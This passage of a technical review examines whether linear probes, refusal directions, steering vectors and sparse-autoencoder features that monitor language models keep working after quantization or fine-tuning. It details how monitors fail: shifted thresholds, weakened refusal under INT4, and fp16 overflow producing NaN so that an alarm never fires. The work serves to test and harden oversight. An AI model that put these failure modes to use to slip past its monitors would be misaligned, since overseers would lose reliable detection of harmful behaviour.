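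At INT4, the new direction had a similarity of 0.9647 with the original, compared with 0.9803 between directions computed from separate halves of the prompts. The standard deviation over random splits was 0.0052, so the INT4 similarity is about three standard deviations lower. Varshney concludes that the direction rotated. The test is conservative because the INT4 and original directions came from the same prompts and so shared most of their sampling error, while the halves shared no prompts.

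At INT8, the two estimates of the direction had a cosine similarity of 0.9999, which puts them less than one degree apart. Varshney reports no detected movement, but the test would miss a small rotation, so this doesn't show that the direction was preserved. Still, with estimates this close, a rotation large enough to matter for steering seems unlikely.

Varshney also argues that the 0.996 similarity Chhabra and Khalili report between full-precision and quantized refusal directions can't be interpreted without the number of prompts. Chhabra and Khalili report using 128 training prompts per class to find the directions. If they used the same prompts for the comparison, the formula predicts a similarity of 0.967 or 0.987 between halves, depending on how $\rho$ changes in a wider model. Their result is above both values, so it gives no sign of a rotation.

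A statistically clear rotation can still be small in practice. Makarov found that NF4 moved the difference in means by 11–13% of its length, and its similarity to the original was 0.993 to 0.996. Rebuilding the vector from a random 80% of the data moved it a quarter to half as far. But an 80% subsample understates sampling error. For an average over $N$ points with variance $v$, the subsample's average differs from the full average with variance $0.25\,v/N$, while the averages of two separate samples differ with variance $2v/N$, which is eight times as much. Distances are therefore $\sqrt 8 \approx 2.8$ times as large, so NF4 moved the vector at most about 1.5 times as far as a fresh dataset would have.

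The lowest similarity in Bhandari and Wade's experiment was 0.945, for Llama's vector under NF4. Braun measured how closely vectors built from fewer examples matched vectors built from 500. On most of 36 datasets, the similarity passed 0.9 with 100 examples and 0.95 with 150. NF4 therefore changed Llama's vector about as much as using 150 examples instead of 500 would. Bhandari and Wade drew new examples five times and released all their vectors, so anyone could compare the five NF4 vectors with one another to check whether Llama's direction really rotated.

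### Probes after quantization and after fine-tuning

In the largest test of probes, *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The four tasks were to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and unsafe prompts among harmless ones that resemble them. Duan then changed the models and applied the probes without retraining them. The 2,520 cases combine two models, four tasks, up to twelve changes, six layers and five training samples.

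The fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains small matrices and adds them to the original weights. Merging these matrices into the weights should make no difference. QLoRA trains such matrices on top of an NF4 model.

| Change to the model | Cases | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 or NF4 | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPTQ or AWQ (weights only) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
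| 8-bit weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Duan suggests that quantization does little damage because it is meant to preserve what the model computes, while fine-tuning is meant to change it. Probes for personal information were the most fragile, with large drops in 57% of cases across all the changes, perhaps partly because two of the seven fine-tuned versions of each model had been trained to remove personal information from text.

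Fine-tuning seems to reduce monitor accuracy whether or not the underlying model is quantized. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) used the same kind of training data for QLoRA and LoRA and found no consistent difference. With 256 examples, AUROC in Qwen2.5-7B fell by 4.8 points under QLoRA and 8.1 under LoRA. With 512, it fell by 5.8 and 5.1. QLoRA looks worse in the table, but its row covers only fine-tuning for safety, while the LoRA rows also include general instructions and privacy.

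Bakker and Louizos also confirmed that quantization alone has little effect in Qwen2.5-7B, reducing AUROC by at most 0.3 points. But in the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, the average loss over six layers was 3.6 points under NF4 and 2.3 under INT8. Most of the loss came from a single layer, where AUROC could therefore have fallen by around 20 points under NF4. An average over layers could hide such a failure, so a monitor that reads only one layer needs to be tested at that layer.

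Their alternative probe, which describes a prompt by the angles between its activations and those of a fixed set of other prompts, was much steadier. When they joined the activations from all six layers into one vector before computing the angles, quantization never reduced the average AUROC by more than 0.3 points. Fine-tuning reduced it by at most 1.2 points in the 7B model and 4.2 in the 3B model. This is possibly because the angles depend most on the layers with the longest activation vectors, so damage to a layer with shorter ones hardly changes them.

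In *NeuroFilter* (2026), probes for detecting privacy attacks also worked about equally well at 4-, 8- and 16-bit precision. But probes trained on the base version of Qwen2.5-7B became less accurate at most layers when applied to the instruction-tuned version.

Fine-tuning usually moved the information that the probes needed without erasing it. New probes on the fine-tuned models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC in Duan's experiments. A repair without labels also worked. Duan ran the same prompts through the old and new models and fitted a matrix $A$ that maps the new activations $h'$ back to the old ones. The old probe then reads

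$$s = w \cdot (A h') + b$$

In a separate test of 216 cases, this repaired all 111 that needed it. The standard was fairly loose, since a repair counted if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or raised it above 0.70. Still, the probes for personal information returned almost exactly to their original AUROC of 0.855, scoring between 0.853 and 0.861. Matrices fitted to mismatched pairs of prompts made the probes worse.

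A working probe doesn't show that a quantized model behaves safely. The model may still represent a request as harmful, which the probe detects, but answer it anyway. Kadadekar reports in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) that quantization can weaken refusal while measures of output quality remain acceptable. According to Varshney, refusal rates in that study fell by 12 to 68 percentage points under INT4. Four standard probing methods didn't distinguish the dangerous cases from the rest.

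### Scores can shift without changing AUROC

Adding the same amount to every score leaves the ranking, and therefore AUROC, unchanged, but it changes how often a monitor with a fixed threshold raises an alarm. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts are normally distributed and the threshold flags 1% of them. If every score rises by half a standard deviation, the false alarm rate rises to 3.4%. A service with a million harmless prompts a day would then get about 34,000 false alarms instead of 10,000.

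Varshney compared such a shift with attenuation, in which the difference between the two classes shrinks but the noise in other directions stays the same. The table shows artificial data. The slope is that of a line fitted to predict the changed scores from the original ones.

| Change | AUROC | Accuracy, old threshold | Accuracy, new threshold | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.804 | 0.735 | 0.719 | 1.00 |
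| Large shift | 0.804 | 0.550 | 0.719 | 1.00 |
| Signal reduced to 60% | 0.759 | 0.675 | 0.685 | 0.69 |
| Signal reduced to 30% | 0.670 | 0.579 | 0.635 | 0.45 |

After the shift, accuracy at the old threshold is close to chance, although AUROC hasn't changed. A new threshold recovers 91% of the accuracy lost relative to a fully retrained probe. After attenuation, it recovers only 17–37%, because the scores have become less informative. The slope distinguishes the two cases and can be measured without labels, using the scores of the same prompts in both models.

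Varshney constructed these changes, so they don't show how often quantization causes either. There is a little direct evidence of attenuation. In the INT4 copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B, activations extended on average only 93% as far along the original refusal direction as they did before quantization. The INT8 copy showed no loss.

Duan's AUROC results therefore don't show whether quantized monitors keep their false-alarm rates. Duan also measured recall (the share of positive cases that a probe catches) at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Median recall fell by 3 to 12 percentage points, depending on the task, but those drops reflect the combined effects of quantization and fine-tuning.

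Individual verdicts can also change while accuracy stays the same, because corrected errors may offset new ones. Khatri (2026) measured these changes in *Same Probe, Different Numbers* without quantizing any weights. Khatri ran three models with different batch sizes (the number of prompts processed together) and different 16- and 32-bit formats, which changes how the hardware rounds intermediate results. Probes on the last prompt token changed their verdict in only 0.076% of cases.

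When the model generated text, rounding sometimes changed which word it chose, and the text then diverged from the unrounded model's. By the twentieth generated token, the probes' classifications differed in 12.9% of the cases where the text had diverged, but in only 0.15% of the others. Overall, 2.8% of classifications changed, but accuracy changed by only about 0.3 percentage points.

Quantization should have the same side effect, since it disturbs activations more than a change of batch size does. Someone testing a monitor on generated text should therefore run the same text through the original and quantized models, as well as letting each model write its own. Otherwise they can't tell whether the probe is damaged or is correctly reading a different answer.

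### Sparse-autoencoder features are more fragile

Researchers use sparse autoencoder features for both monitoring and steering. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) applied an existing autoencoder to layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B before and after rounding the model's weights. A feature counts as surviving if its activations before and after rounding correlate above 0.9 over the same tokens, and as damaged if they correlate below 0.5.

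| Bits | Change in perplexity | Features that survive | Damaged features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% | 0% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% | 0% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% | 5.9% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% | 54.7% |

At 7 bits, perplexity improved even though almost a fifth of the features no longer met the standard. Features with high peak activations were much more likely to survive. At 6 bits, 92% of features in the top quarter by peak activation survived, compared with 5% in the bottom quarter. Pythia-70M lost features at a similar rate.

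Duan's unquantized Gemma had a perplexity of 459 on short blocks of Wikipedia text and 46 on longer ones, far above the 8.05 that *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* reports for the same model on Wikipedia text. A missing start token could explain much of the gap, since Gemma models predict badly without one. If so, the features came from a model that wasn't working normally, and the improvement at 7 bits means little.

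The rounding method was also simple, with one step size for each output of a weight matrix. At 4 bits it raised perplexity by 46%, far more than engineers would accept, so better 4-bit methods may preserve more features.

The survival standard is also stricter than it may seem. Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.983 because its scores separate two equally common classes by three standard deviations. If quantization adds independent noise that lowers the correlation between old and new scores to 0.9, AUROC falls to 0.945. The median loss in Duan's probe tests was at most 0.006, so most probes probably stayed well above the level at which a feature counts as surviving. A probe for a strong distinction can therefore keep working even when most individual features don't survive, but a monitor that relies on one weakly active feature may fail.

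### Where massive activations could still matter

Duan's probes read the last token of the prompt, where massive activations are usually absent. In Qwen2.5-7B, those activations appear around layer 4 and last until layer 27. Duan tested six layers from 4 to 24, all inside that range or at its edge. The probes did equally well at all six under quantization, but with no layers clearly outside the range to compare against, this doesn't show whether compressed layers are safer or riskier than uncompressed ones.

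Few of the tests round activations, where outliers cause engineers the most trouble. NF4, GPTQ and AWQ round only weights. Only LLM.int8() and the SmoothQuant-style scaling in 120 of Duan's cases, all from one model, also round activations, and both methods protect against outliers. None of these studies tests a steering vector or monitor with 4-bit activations.

A monitor that averages over all tokens of a prompt could be more vulnerable, even if engineers round only the weights. Suppose the first token has a value of 2,500 in one dimension and quantization changes it by 1%. In a 20-token prompt, the average in that dimension moves by 1.25, several times the size of a typical activation. Because the first token's value is nearly the same in every prompt, the averages for all prompts of the same length would shift by about the same amount. This might change the false-alarm rate but hardly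 affect AUROC. Leaving the first token out of the average would prevent the shift.

Large activations have already broken probes in one model, even though its weights weren't quantized. Khatri found that activations in Gemma-3-4B exceed 65,504, the largest number that the 16-bit format fp16 can represent. From the middle of the network onwards, every activation that Khatri recorded in fp16 was "not a number" (NaN), including those of the last prompt token. The model ran normally in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with a much wider range. In most programming languages, testing whether NaN exceeds a threshold returns false, so a monitor that doesn't check for NaN separately would never raise an alarm.
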